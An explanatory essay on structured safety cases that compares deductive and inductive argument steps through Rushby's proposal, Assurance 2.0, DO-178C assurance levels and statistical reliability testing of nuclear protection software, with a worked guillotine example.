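# Deductive and statistical evidence in structured safety cases

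## What a structured safety case is and how its steps support a claim

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear reactors, offshore oil platforms, railway signalling and aircraft. A regulator or another independent assessor usually reads the case before the system goes into service. "Assurance case" is the wider term, covering similar arguments about any property, such as security. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, defines the aim as a clear and defensible argument that a system is *acceptably* safe in a *particular context*. Nobody can argue that a system is absolutely safe, or safe in every conceivable use, since even a house brick can be dangerous if misused.

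A structured safety case splits its argument into small steps that a reader can inspect one at a time. In each step, a few statements support a single further statement, and the lowest-level statements rest on evidence such as test reports. Engineers disagree about how strongly the statements in a step must support its conclusion, because they disagree about where in the argument doubt belongs.

### Who writes the case and who judges it

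The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates British nuclear sites. Its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) states that the dutyholder, the organisation responsible for the site, writes and owns the safety case. ONR's inspectors then judge whether the case is adequate, using ONR's guide *Safety cases*. Under that guide, a dutyholder should point out where its case is optimistic, uncertain or weak, and should allow for uncertainty without piling one pessimistic assumption on another. The guide replaced two older ones in 2026 because ONR wanted safety cases to be working documents again, ones that operators use to run a plant, and less of an exercise in satisfying the regulator.

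Putting the burden on the operator was a reform. Early safety rules prescribed how to build things, for example by requiring rivet holes to be drilled rather than punched, and a company that followed the rules had met its obligations. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces the change through British industry. British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases for reactor designs in the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens proposed that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it. Regulators would set goals and leave the methods open.

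The offshore oil industry was late to adopt safety cases. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry into the disaster made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Rushby reports that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade. The figure doesn't show how much of that fall was due to safety cases, because there is no comparison group and the inquiry made 105 other recommendations.

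### From narrative to structure

The early nuclear safety cases were long prose accounts of a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, Britain considered switching to an American reactor type that relied more on computers, including for the emergency shutdown system. The engineers working on the safety case found no good way to include computers in it. According to Rushby, they responded by requiring an explicit argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals.

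For years, though, people kept writing that argument as ordinary prose, which was hard to review. Kelly complains of cases with hundreds of pages of fault analysis and almost nothing on what the analysis was supposed to show. He remarks that a company can have a document titled "Safety Case" and still have no safety case. He reprints a passage from a real industrial case in which the reader has to look up a section of one document and then "hazard 17" in another. The reader learns only at the very end, in a subordinate clause, that the engineers are still gathering data to find out how big the problem is, an uncertainty that should have made a reviewer stop.

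This frustration led to two notations in the 1990s. Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), from the London consultancy Adelard, represents a case as a tree of claims, with a written argument at each junction and evidence at the bottom. A claim is a statement that is true or false. Each argument explains why the claims below it, called subclaims, support the claim above.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, uses much the same parts under other names. Claims are "goals" in rectangles, the reasoning between them is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and references to evidence are "solutions" in circles. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. Rushby finds that the two notations differ mostly in emphasis, with CAE focusing more on the written justification of each step and GSN on the overall structure. An argument can be bad in either notation, and the Safety-Critical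 Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) explicitly warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument.

### A small example

Suppose a print shop wants to install a paper guillotine, a machine with a heavy powered blade. A light beam runs across the cutting area, and the blade is meant to stop when a hand breaks the beam. A very small safety case for this invented machine could look like this:

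- Top claim: the guillotine will not injure its operator in normal use.
  - Subclaim 1: the blade never strikes the operator's hand. *Evidence: a test report. Technicians pushed a dummy hand through the beam 3,000 times, and the blade stopped short each time.*
  - Subclaim 2: the casing never gives the operator an electric shock. *Evidence: an electrician's inspection record.*
  - Side-claim: a blade strike and a shock from the casing are the only ways in which the guillotine can injure its operator in normal use. *Evidence: a hazard analysis.*

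"The blade never strikes the operator's hand" is a leaf claim because it sits at the end of a branch and evidence supports it directly. The step from the subclaims and the side-claim to the top claim is an interior step, which connects claims to another claim and contains no evidence.

The side-claim is an extra subclaim that closes a gap. Without it, a critic could accept that the blade and the casing are harmless and still ask what else might hurt somebody. GSN lets the author record such a statement as an assumption, and the standard's own example is that all credible hazards are known. But SCSC defines an assumption as a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsubstantiated. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want evidence for the side-claim, as for any other claim. On their view, the print shop must have looked for other hazards, by a method that the case describes,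 before it can claim that its list is complete.

A reviewer points out that a nicked blade can throw off splinters of steel. This is a defeater, a specific doubt that, if correct, undermines part of the case. It challenges the side-claim, because the list of hazards would be incomplete. The print shop might defeat the defeater by showing that the blade's alloy cannot splinter. Or it might fit a screen, add a third subclaim about splinters, and extend the side-claim to cover them.

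Defeaters can also challenge the evidence. If the 3,000 trials took place on a prototype with a better brake, the test report provides little evidence about the machine in the shop. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater. An accident record from another shop, where the same model did strike a hand, would be a rebutting defeater, since it is evidence that the claim is false. Rushby compares defeaters, which are ways an argument can go wrong, to hazards, which are ways a system can go wrong, and suggests searching for defeaters as systematically as for hazards.

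### Deductive and inductive steps

A step is deductive if the claim must be true whenever all its subclaims are true. The guillotine's interior step is deductive because, if only two things can injure an operator and neither ever happens, the machine never injures an operator, whatever the facts about blades or electricity.

Delete the side-claim and the step becomes inductive: true subclaims make the claim likely but do not guarantee it. The blade and the casing are the obvious dangers, so an experienced engineer might well be content. The splinters are still there, however, and nothing in the written argument would now lead a reader to ask about them. Rushby marks the difference with two connectives. Write B for the subclaim about the blade, E for the one about electric shock, H for the side-claim about the list of hazards and S for the top claim. The two versions of the step are then

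B AND E AND H IMPLIES S

B AND E SUGGESTS S

In practice, safety cases contain both deductive and inductive steps. According to the GSN standard, someone who draws two goals under a third asserts that their truth is "sufficient to establish" the third, which sounds deductive. But Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the steps in present-day cases are often inductive, and a diagram looks the same for both kinds of step unless its author adds a label.

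The link between the test report and its leaf claim, by contrast, is inductive in every safety case. Three thousand successful stops do not guarantee the next one, and the report covers stops on a test rig, whereas the claim is about future stops in a print shop.

In the literature on safety cases, an argument is "inductive" if its premises, the statements it starts from, strongly support its conclusion but do not prove it. The word can be confusing, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call it an unfortunate choice. Mathematical induction is a way of proving that something holds for every whole number, and such a proof is deductive. In the sciences, "induction" usually means inferring a general rule from a limited set of observations.

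### Valid and sound

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true. In one of Rushby's examples, all men are mortal and Spiderman is a man, therefore Spiderman is mortal. This argument is valid, and its only problem is the second premise. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

The guillotine's argument is valid once the side-claim is added. If the electrician had not connected the light beam to anything, the argument would still be valid, but it would be unsound because the subclaim about the blade would be false. A reviewer therefore has to check validity and the premises separately. To check validity, the reviewer reads the steps and asks whether each conclusion follows, and a computer can help once somebody has put the steps into a formal language. Checking the premises requires people who know about brakes,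 wiring and print shops.

Strictly, a sound argument must have true premises, and no reviewer can certify that they are true. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use a weaker standard, under which the premises must be reasonable or plausible, and the conclusion is then reasonable or plausible too. Inductive arguments are harder to grade. Logicians call a good one "cogent", but Rushby points out that there is no generally accepted way to measure cogency, so reviewers must rely heavily on their own judgement.

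### Probability in a claim and confidence in a claim

A test report can't easily support the word "never", so a realistic case would instead claim that the safety system fails to stop the blade less than once in every 1,000 times a hand enters the cutting area. Engineers call this figure the probability of failure on demand, or pfd, where a "demand" is any occasion on which the system has to act. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) expressly allow such claims in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* and give a pfd below 1 in 10,000 as their example.

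A claim about a probability is still either true or false, so it can be used in a deductive step like any other claim. Suppose one claim is that the probability of the blade failing to stop is below 1/1,000 each time a hand enters the cutting area, and another is that a hand enters at most ten times a year. The expected number of failures is then below 10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01 a year, or fewer than one per hundred years on average. If both claims are true, this result must be true, so the step is deductive even though its conclusion is about chance.

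"We are 95% sure of it" instead states the assessors' confidence, the subjective probability they attach to the claim being true. The remaining 5% is their doubt. Rushby stresses that this confidence is a different kind of probability from the failure rate, and that it applies to the case for the system rather than to the system itself. Confidence can therefore be high even when the system is unreliable, as when an engineer is 99% sure that a worn-out guillotine fails one time in ten.

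Confidence is also harder to calculate with. If the assessors are 95% sure of the failure rate and 95% sure of the ten hands a year, the chance that both claims are true could be anything from 90% to 95%, depending on how much the two doubts overlap, which the claims themselves don't determine.

A pfd mainly expresses aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance variation in the world, such as the moment at which a sensor burns out. A confidence level mainly expresses epistemic uncertainty, which is incomplete knowledge of the world. For example, nobody in the print shop may know whether the tested brake is the one in the machine. Another thousand trials may make the engineers surer of the failure rate, but lowering the rate requires a change to the system, such as a better sensor. In Rushby's account, engineers can do little about chance variation beyond measuring it and designing around it, but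 they are responsible for controlling the gaps in their own knowledge and reasoning.

Some of those gaps will remain when the guillotine goes into service. If the print shop is not quite certain that it has found every hazard, it must decide where in the argument to allow that uncertainty. It can leave the interior step inductive and call the top claim probable. Or it can state as a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete, keep the step deductive, and place the doubt in the hazard analysis that supports the side-claim. Many working engineers do not use the second approach for every interior step in a case, but Rushby's 2015 proposal does, as does the Assurance 2.0 framework he later developed with Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and City, University of London.

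## Rushby's 2015 proposal and Assurance 2.0: deductive steps inside, evidence at the ends

John Rushby is a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California. In his 2015 paper *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, he proposes judging the two kinds of step in a safety case by different standards. Assessors weigh the evidence when a claim rests on evidence, and check that the claim follows by deductive logic when it rests on other claims. He calls the idea simple, even obvious, but had not seen anyone spell it out.

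### Simple form and the threshold

The rule works only if no step mixes claims with evidence, so the author first puts the argument into what Rushby calls simple form, in which every step rests either on subclaims alone or on evidence alone. A mixed step is easy to convert. Suppose the print shop had argued that its guillotine is safe by citing both the subclaim about the blade and the electrician's inspection record, which is evidence. The author inserts a new subclaim, "the casing never gives the operator an electric shock", and supports it with the record. The step to the top claim then rests only on subclaims.

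Assessors then judge how strongly the evidence supports each leaf claim. If the weight of evidence passes a threshold, they accept the claim as a "settled fact" and use it as a premise. Rushby wants this judgement to draw on probability theory, particularly confirmation measures, which express how well evidence discriminates between a claim and its negation. Assessors may apply these ideas informally and don't have to assign numbers. A claim that falls short of the threshold stays out of the argument until somebody finds better evidence for it.

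Evidence for a claim is cumulative, so test results and a code review together support the claim that a program is correct more strongly than either does alone. Subclaims don't add up like this, because the reasoning step fails if any one of them is false, however well established the others are. Rushby traces the difference to what people can observe. An engineer can measure a length directly but can only infer correctness from indirect signs, and so collects several.

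Rushby defines an argument in simple form as sound if every interior step is deductively valid and every leaf claim passes its threshold. The argument as a whole is still inductive because the leaf claims are unproved, which leaves the top claim unproved too. In principle, though, all the uncertainty is now in the assessment of evidence.

### Two reasons for deductive interior steps

The first of Rushby's two reasons for deductive steps is that people can check them one at a time, which matters because safety cases are usually too large for anyone to grasp whole. For each step, the reviewer asks whether the subclaims truly imply the claim. In his longer report of the same year, Rushby prefers deductive steps mainly because this task is clear. The reviewer also asks whether the people who establish each claim and the people who use it mean the same thing by it.

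Rushby's example comes from DO-178C, the guidelines for software on civil aircraft. One passage covers reviews of the high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. He reads it as an argument that these requirements correctly represent the system requirements, which state what the wider system must do. The main subclaims are that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements and are traceable to them.

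To test the step, a reviewer imagines a situation in which the conclusion is false and looks for a subclaim that rules it out. Suppose the high-level requirements include a behaviour that the system requirements never mention. Compliance doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only behaviour that the system requirements do mention. Traceability should, but if "traceable" covers only conditions that somebody wrote out explicitly, a default clause for "all other cases" could still allow an unintended behaviour. The reviewer then has to define "traceable" more precisely and recheck the argument for it. The reviewer can do all this without knowing the rest of the case.

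An inductive step is different because its author admits a gap. Rushby argues that if the author thinks the gap is insignificant, the step might as well be called deductive. If the author thinks something elsewhere in the case covers it, a reviewer can't judge the step on its own.

Rushby's dilemma leaves out an author who thinks the gap is small but real. A reviewer could then check, locally, that the subclaims make the claim very likely. But steps that are only likely can't always be chained together the way implications can. Being a penguin guarantees being a bird, and being a bird makes it likely that an animal can fly, but penguins can't fly. A reviewer could rightly approve both steps and still reach a false conclusion. This problem supports Rushby's preference for deductive steps better than his dilemma does.

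Rushby also cites a study in which Greenwell and colleagues examined three published assurance cases and found fallacious reasoning in all of them. Different reviewers found different errors. Rushby expects that a deductive form would make such fallacies rarer and easier to detect. He may be right, but none of the three cases used deductive arguments, so the study provides no comparison.

Rushby's second reason is that nobody can measure the gap in an inductive step. Write p1 to pn for the subclaims and c for the claim above them. The inductive step is

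p1 AND p2 AND ... AND pn SUGGESTS c

Rushby assumes that some missing premise, a, would make the step deductive, perhaps after small changes to the existing subclaims:

a AND p1 AND p2 AND ... AND pn IMPLIES c

If nobody can imagine any such premise, the original step was a fallacy. Otherwise the doubt in the step is doubt about a. An author who knew anything about a would be irresponsible to leave it out, so the author who left it out must be ignorant of it. Rushby concludes that the author can't estimate the doubt. In the guillotine case, a is the statement that the blade and the casing are the only dangers, and an author who has never thought about flying splinters can't say how much they matter.

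### Confidence claims

Some authors try to strengthen an inductive step with confidence claims, which are extra claims that are supposed to support the argument if true but would not invalidate it if false. The DO-178C passage on high-level requirements lists five objectives besides compliance and traceability, including that the requirements be verifiable. Requirements could represent the system's needs perfectly and still be hard to verify, so it isn't obvious what verifiability contributes to the conclusion.

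According to Rushby, if a confidence claim excludes circumstances in which the step would fail, it is part of the missing premise a, and the author should add it as an ordinary subclaim. If it explains why the subclaims support the conclusion, it belongs in the written justification of the step. Rushby knows of no method for working out what any other confidence claim contributes, and so no way to tell when a case has enough of them. Authors are tempted to keep adding more "just in case".

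Hawkins and colleagues had already complained about the rambling arguments that result. They proposed moving confidence claims out of the main safety argument and linking them to it at marked points. Rushby agrees that this makes a safety case easier to read, but it doesn't help an assessor evaluate the claims.

Rushby does allow some of this material at the ends of the argument. A successful test is stronger evidence if the specification was clear enough to test against. An assessment of the specification's testability can therefore count as evidence, and assessors weigh it together with the test results.

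### From a rule to a method

Assurance 2.0 keeps the rule and adds instructions for following it. Most steps acquire a side-claim, like the one about the guillotine's list of hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, write the logic of such a step as

side-claim IMPLIES (subclaims IMPLY claim)

which is logically equivalent to

(side-claim AND subclaims) IMPLIES claim

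Logically, a side-claim is just another subclaim, but it has a separate name and place in the diagram so that reviewers will look at it. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, about a test procedure, the subclaims are that the method for judging test outcomes is sound, the procedure is sound, and the engineers tested the actual software. The side-claim is that nothing else threatens the soundness of the testing. Supporting it requires evidence much like a hazard analysis.

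Authors build the argument from five kinds of step, called building blocks:

- *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, for example one subclaim for each hazard or component. The side-claim states that the parts are complete and that whatever holds for each of them holds for the whole.
- *Substitution* replaces a claim about one property or one description of the system with a claim about another. An author might move from a claim about a design to a claim about the program that implements it.
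- *Concretion* makes a vague claim precise, for example by turning "reliable enough" into a maximum failure rate.
- *Calculation* derives a value from other values, as when the expected failures per year follow from the failures per demand and the demands per year.
- *Evidence incorporation* connects a leaf claim to its evidence.

The short list of standard blocks is meant to spare authors what Bloomfield and Rushby call the "bewilderment of choice". Steps in a free-form argument can have any structure, so the author has to work out what would make each one valid. The author can instead look up the kind of side-claim a standard block needs.

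Evidence usually enters in two stages. The leaf claim states only what somebody measured, for instance that the tests ran and reached a certain coverage. A substitution step then leads to a useful claim, such as that the program contains no unreachable code. The line between weighing evidence and deducing claims is less clear here than in the 2015 proposal. The substitution looks like an interior step, but Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to weigh the evidence against the useful claim, because a measurement can be accurate and still irrelevant.

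Many steps need specialist knowledge, and Assurance 2.0 keeps that knowledge outside the argument, in separately reviewed "theories". Bloomfield and Rushby explain this with a teaching example by Michael Holloway of NASA. A teenager, Jon, asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game, and the father wants an assurance case for Tim. Holloway's case has four parts: Tim meets the legal requirements, has not had an accident, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing in his life that would make him drive worse than usual.

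These four sound sensible, but we still need reasons for choosing them and for believing they are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that road safety researchers write a theory of safe driving by young men, including statistics and risk factors, and that other specialists review it. The case for Tim would cite the theory and show that it applies to him, with side-claims covering the theory's credibility. Other parents could then use the same theory. In engineering, similar theories might explain what a certain kind of test can establish, or how a system tolerates faults.

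### When to stop, and when an inductive step may stay

Authors also need to know when they have looked hard enough for mistakes. Assurance 2.0 uses a criterion from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. A justification is indefeasible if people have considered doubts and objections so thoroughly that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision.

Some doubts may remain, provided people know about them and have consciously accepted them. For example, engineers may design a system to survive any two faults and have good evidence that no expected mission will produce more. A third fault is still possible, so they record that possibility, estimate its likelihood and consequences, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The case would no longer be indefeasible if they had noticed the possibility but never made that decision, or if there might be relevant doubts they had failed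 to discover. Nobody can prove that a search has found every doubt, so in practice people have to judge when they have searched enough.

Assurance 2.0 treats inductive steps more leniently than the 2015 rule does. A case inevitably has gaps early in a project, so an author can mark a step as inductive, attach a defeater to it, or add a side-claim reading "something missing here" with no supporting evidence. Adding the side-claim makes the step formally deductive while keeping it visibly unfinished.

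In a finished case, Bloomfield and Rushby want the argument to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". They now treat deductive steps as a strong default, but concede that some steps can't credibly be made deductive. The author must then cover the gap with an explicit assumption, which needs its own justification, or accept it as a residual risk after judging it to be small.

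### Whether the doubt only moves

Making a step deductive is perhaps too easy, because any bad argument becomes valid if we add the premise "if these subclaims are true, so is the claim". For example, it is valid to argue that a guillotine is green, that if it is green it is safe, and that it is therefore safe. But the doubt about the step is now a doubt about the added premise, and we have no more reason than before to think the guillotine is safe.

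A defender of Assurance 2.0 can reply that the new premise makes the doubt explicit, and that somebody has to support that premise with evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby object to inductive steps because each one "harbors an anonymous doubt", which a reviewer can neither look up nor assign to anyone. A reviewer can at least add a written side-claim to a list of things to investigate.

How much this helps depends on whether evidence can bear on the side-claim. Reviewers can examine "The list of hazards is complete" by asking who compiled the list, which method they used and what that method has missed before. They can ask little about "These subclaims are sufficient", because its only support is the argument it was supposed to repair. No rule of logic ensures that evidence can bear on a side-claim, so reviewers have to send back the ones where it can't.

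Even a specific side-claim can be incomplete, and Rushby considers an objection of this kind from the philosophy of science. It is a law of physics that a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, but the law fails if an unyielding casing encloses the bar or someone is hammering one end flat, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought such "provisos" raise a real problem for how people understand and test scientific theories, though other philosophers disagree. If laws of nature need an open-ended list of provisos, a claim about a whole aircraft surely does too, and it would then be more honest to call every interior step inductive.

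Rushby argues that labelling the step inductive gives a reviewer nothing to act on, because nobody can estimate the effect of a proviso that nobody has thought of. An author who calls the step deductive commits to the listed conditions as the only ones that matter ("this is where we make our stand"). Rushby admits that this is hubris, philosophically speaking, but expects such a definite statement to provoke better review. It might, but it might also lead a tired reviewer to assume that the hard thinking is done, and Rushby cites no experiment that would settle the question.

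Bloomfield and Rushby's *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) treats interior steps as premises of the overall proof, just like leaf claims. People believe a leaf claim because of the evidence, and an interior step because they have understood its justification. But a reviewer can misunderstand a justification and wrongly agree that two subclaims entail a third. All the uncertainty is therefore in the evidence only if the reviewers have judged the interior steps correctly.

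### "Assurance is hard"

Engineers worry, more practically, that strictly deductive steps may be very hard to write, and a whole case made of them harder still. Rushby replies that assurance *is* hard. He thinks that if an inductive step looks simpler, it is only because the author has left out the difficult part.

Rushby notes that regulations may fix the top claim and the available evidence may fix some of the leaf claims, but authors can choose the claims in between. He hopes that well-chosen subclaims will make a safety case manageable, as good lemmas, the intermediate results on the way to a theorem, can do for a proof. He speculates that this will work better for software, where the top claim is that a program is correct, than for whole systems, where the top claim is that they are safe. He adds that experiments are needed.

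A critic could still prefer well-supported subclaims that only suggest the conclusion over subclaims that imply it but have poor evidence. Rushby calls this a false dilemma because neither option is satisfactory. If nobody can build a better argument for the system as designed, he says, the engineers should change the design. That is sound advice for a company still designing its system, but it doesn't help an assessor who has to judge an existing system on the available evidence.

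### Whether a track record could measure the gap

We can sometimes estimate the doubt without knowing what is missing, although Rushby's second reason assumes we can't. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, suppose a company has used one method of hazard analysis on 200 machines, and years of use have revealed an overlooked hazard in six of them. The company can roughly estimate that the method produces an incomplete list 3% of the time, even though it doesn't know what the next list will lack.

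Bloomfield and Rushby come close to this view. They write that people should judge a hazard analysis by the method's historical record, the reasons behind it and the diligence of the people who do it. In 2015, Rushby also noted that experience supports DO-178C. Aeroplanes were extraordinarily safe, and nobody had traced a serious incident to faulty software, although some incidents came from faulty software requirements.

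Such records have several limitations. The company's 3% counts only the hazards that have been found, so the true figure may be higher. The aviation record reflects the combined work of engineers, pilots and regulators, so it doesn't show how reliable any single type of argument is. Rushby points out that it is also unclear how relevant past experience is when the methods or systems are new. Many steps in a safety case are unique, so they have no record at all.

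Where a good record exists, it fits into Rushby's scheme. The company states as a side-claim that its list of hazards is complete, cites the 200 machines as evidence, and lets the assessors decide whether that is good enough. The possibility of a track record shows that Rushby put his reason too strongly, because people can sometimes estimate a gap without knowing what is in it, but it doesn't show that interior steps should be inductive.

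The absence of a record is more awkward for Rushby. The assessors then know as little about the side-claim as they knew about the missing premise, and writing the premise down has not supplied a number. They still have to decide whether the evidence for it passes the threshold, but they now have a definite question to argue about and possibly a reason to collect data.

### Natural-language deductivism

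Bloomfield and Rushby call their style of argument natural-language deductivism. They treat an argument in ordinary words as an informal counterpart of a proof, but its premises need only be plausible. They report that the philosopher Trudy Govier coined the phrase as a pejorative, and say they adopt it "with pride".

Govier's *Problems in Argument Analysis and Evaluation* is about analysing everyday arguments. People rarely state all their premises, and a deductivist fills in whatever would make the argument valid. Looking back on her chapter *Is a Theory of Argument Possible*, Govier writes that she still resists this. A reconstructed argument can be clear and cogent without accurately representing what the speaker meant. She also finds that people who would not defend deductivism as a theory still use it to decide what a missing premise was.

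Another common objection is that deductivism leaves no room for degrees of support. Rushby quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin: scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics, Peterson is a Swede, so almost certainly Peterson is not a Roman Catholic. This argument is reasonable but not deductive. Adding the premise that Peterson isn't one of the exceptions would make it deductive and remove the "almost certainly", but that premise comes close to assuming the conclusion.

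According to *Logical Dialectics* (2002), Leo Groarke defends deductivism with Occam's razor, the principle that one should not assume more kinds of thing than necessary. He concludes that there is no need for a separate class of inductive arguments, and he treats people who argue in natural language as attempting deductive arguments. He can then attribute any weakness that others would find in the inference to a premise that is plausible but uncertain. *Logical Dialectics* finds his account illuminating but maintains that it ignores some essential elements of everyday arguments.

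Rushby is less ambitious than Groarke because he allows inductive support at the ends of the argument. In a safety case, the Swedish statistics would be evidence, and "Peterson is not a Roman Catholic" would be a leaf claim. Assessors could judge the evidence strong enough to accept the claim, even though the evidence doesn't entail it. Toulmin's example is therefore a much less serious problem for Rushby's theory than for one on which *all* good support is deductive.

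Govier's point about accuracy also has less force here, because Assurance 2.0 is mainly advice for people writing new arguments. Godden (2005), in *Deductivism as an interpretative strategy*, rejects deductivism as a general standard for good arguments but allows a deductive reading when the arguer aims at the deductive standard or ought to. Someone who writes an Assurance 2.0 case has announced that aim. Shecaira (2018), in *The Value of Methodological Deductivism in Argument Construction*, recommends valid arguments with plausible premises for what they contribute to a discussion, which is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's reason.

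Her warning matters more when somebody reconstructs an argument that other people never wrote down. If the reconstruction is deductive, readers may not be able to tell whether the original reasoning was also deductive or the analyst supplied the missing premises. This problem arises with aircraft software.

### Aircraft software: four levels of assurance

DO-178C sets levels of assurance according to the harm that a software failure could cause. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. By Rushby's count, developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D. It seems reasonable to spend less effort on less dangerous software. But if 71 objectives make up a sound argument, how can the argument still be sound with only 26 of them?

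Rushby considers three ways of weakening a case. He rejects one of them, dropping subclaims, because a deductive step that needs all its premises is no longer deductive if one is missing. If the step still holds without the premise, the premise was redundant and should not have been included.

The author could instead keep every subclaim and accept less evidence for some of them, which Rushby allows. Suppose testers only have to run every branch of the code, and no longer have to show that each condition in the program's decisions independently affects the outcome. The subclaims and the steps between them don't change, and the case is still sound by his definition, with a lower threshold for the evidence, but people should have less confidence in it. He advises lowering the thresholds fairly evenly, because the weakest leaf claim seems to determine the strength of the whole case.

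These two options can describe the same evidence and the same doubt. For example, an assessor could say that tests that run every branch give modest support to the strong claim that the program does nothing unintended. Or the assessor could say that the tests give excellent support to a weaker claim, that the program did nothing unintended on any branch during testing, and that this weaker claim suggests the stronger one. Rushby accepts the first description and rejects the second. He calls his reason "pragmatic", because there is a rigorous procedure for evaluating deductive steps and none for inductive ones. He wants to put the doubt where assessors have some method for dealing with it, even if that doesn't reduce it.

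It is hard to tell whether DO-178C removes claims or only lowers a threshold for evidence when it requires fewer objectives. Bloomfield and Rushby write that its objectives roughly correspond to leaf claims. If so, going from 71 objectives to 69 would remove claims, which Rushby rejects. But some objectives, such as the one about verifiable requirements, could instead count as evidence for another claim, and removing them would only lower a threshold. DO-178C doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't include an explicit argument for its objectives. In his longer 2015 report, Rushby says that even if the implicit case for Level A were totally sound, the cases for the lower levels could not be, since they are deliberately flawed.

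Rushby also accepts the remaining option, which is to restructure the argument. He relies on Holloway's attempt to reconstruct the reasoning implicit in DO-178C. At Level C, developers write high-level requirements, refine them into detailed low-level requirements, and then write the program. The argument connects the program to the high-level requirements through the low-level ones. Level D omits the low-level requirements and all their objectives, so the argument connects the program directly to the high-level requirements.

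Both versions can be deductive, and their shared evidence can meet the same thresholds. Level C is still clearly the stronger argument, so Rushby concludes that the strength of a case depends on more than validity and thresholds. He suspects that it also depends on how well the argument withstands challenges. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper gives a more specific explanation. Level D makes a larger leap from the program to its requirements, and an author who tries to make that leap deductive will struggle to justify the side-claims.

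## Reactor protection software: turning test runs into a reliability claim

British nuclear engineers often run finished software thousands of times on randomly chosen simulated emergencies to measure how often it fails, a measurement that DO-178C does not require. They use the results to argue for a claim about the software's probability of failure on demand (pfd). Both the evidence and the claim are probabilistic, so this is a good case for examining whether the steps above the evidence can still be deductive.

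### What a protection system does and what regulators ask for

A reactor protection system monitors measurements such as temperature, pressure and the rate of the nuclear reaction. When they indicate a dangerous fault, it shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling. Years may pass between these demands on the system, so engineers describe its reliability as a probability of failure on demand (pfd) rather than as failures per hour.

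In 1989 a minister told the British Parliament that the Sizewell B reactor would have two protection systems (Hansard, 1989). A computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would protect against the more likely ones. According to ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, the two systems together had to fail less than once in ten million demands. That typically meant a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1/1,000 for the primary system multiplied by 1/10,000 for the secondary. The multiplication is correct only if the two systems fail independently, and the justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR still considers it an open question whether anyone can demonstrate such independence between two complex computer systems.

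The primary system's software needed its own safety case. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the nuclear inspectorate wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to production. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes the plan for part of that testing. In the second half of 1992, engineers would connect a representative set of the equipment to a test harness built by Rolls-Royce and Associates, then run the system.

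ONR's current guide has much the same structure. The dutyholder must show "production excellence" and commission independent checks of the finished system. ONR highly recommends statistical testing, which can contribute to either part. But it wants the case for the software to rest mainly on what it calls deterministic methods, such as following recognised standards and analysing the code, with statistics in support. "Deterministic" doesn't mean deductive here, since a company can follow every standard and still write faulty software.

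Eleven regulators and technical support organisations, including ONR, take a similar position in the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026). They hold that assessors need evidence about the development process and staff competence, as well as verification and testing of the finished code.

Much of the testing in a nuclear safety case is not statistical. In March 2024, ONR inspected the functional testing of the protection system for Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset. ONR (2024) describes the system as large, complex and software-based, and says testing plays a significant role in its safety justification. Functional tests check whether each function does what its specification requires. They can find faults, but testers can't estimate a pfd from them unless they choose the demands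 at random.

### From failure-free tests to a number

A program in the same state with the same inputs normally does the same thing every time, so the randomness in its failures comes from which demand occurs next. If a program mishandles one particular combination of pressure and temperature, its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the probability that the next demand has that combination.

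Suppose the pfd is p. The program then handles a random demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and handles N independent demands correctly with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is 0.001 and N is 4,603, this comes to about 0.01. So a system that fails once in a thousand demands has only a 1% chance of getting through all 4,603 tests, and a worse system has an even smaller chance. Statisticians express this as 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001. In general,

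confidence that the pfd is below p = 1 − (1 − p)^N

To find the number of tests, solve for N:

N = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

For 99% confidence and p = 0.001, this is ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) = 4,602.9, which rounds up to 4,603. The table gives the number of failure-free tests for other targets.

| pfd below | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
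| 1/1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1/10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

ONR quotes rounded versions of two figures in the bottom row. It wants 95% to 99% confidence when the tests support a safety case, but accepts 50% for a best estimate in a model of the whole plant's risk. It also considers 1/10,000 the lowest pfd that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system.

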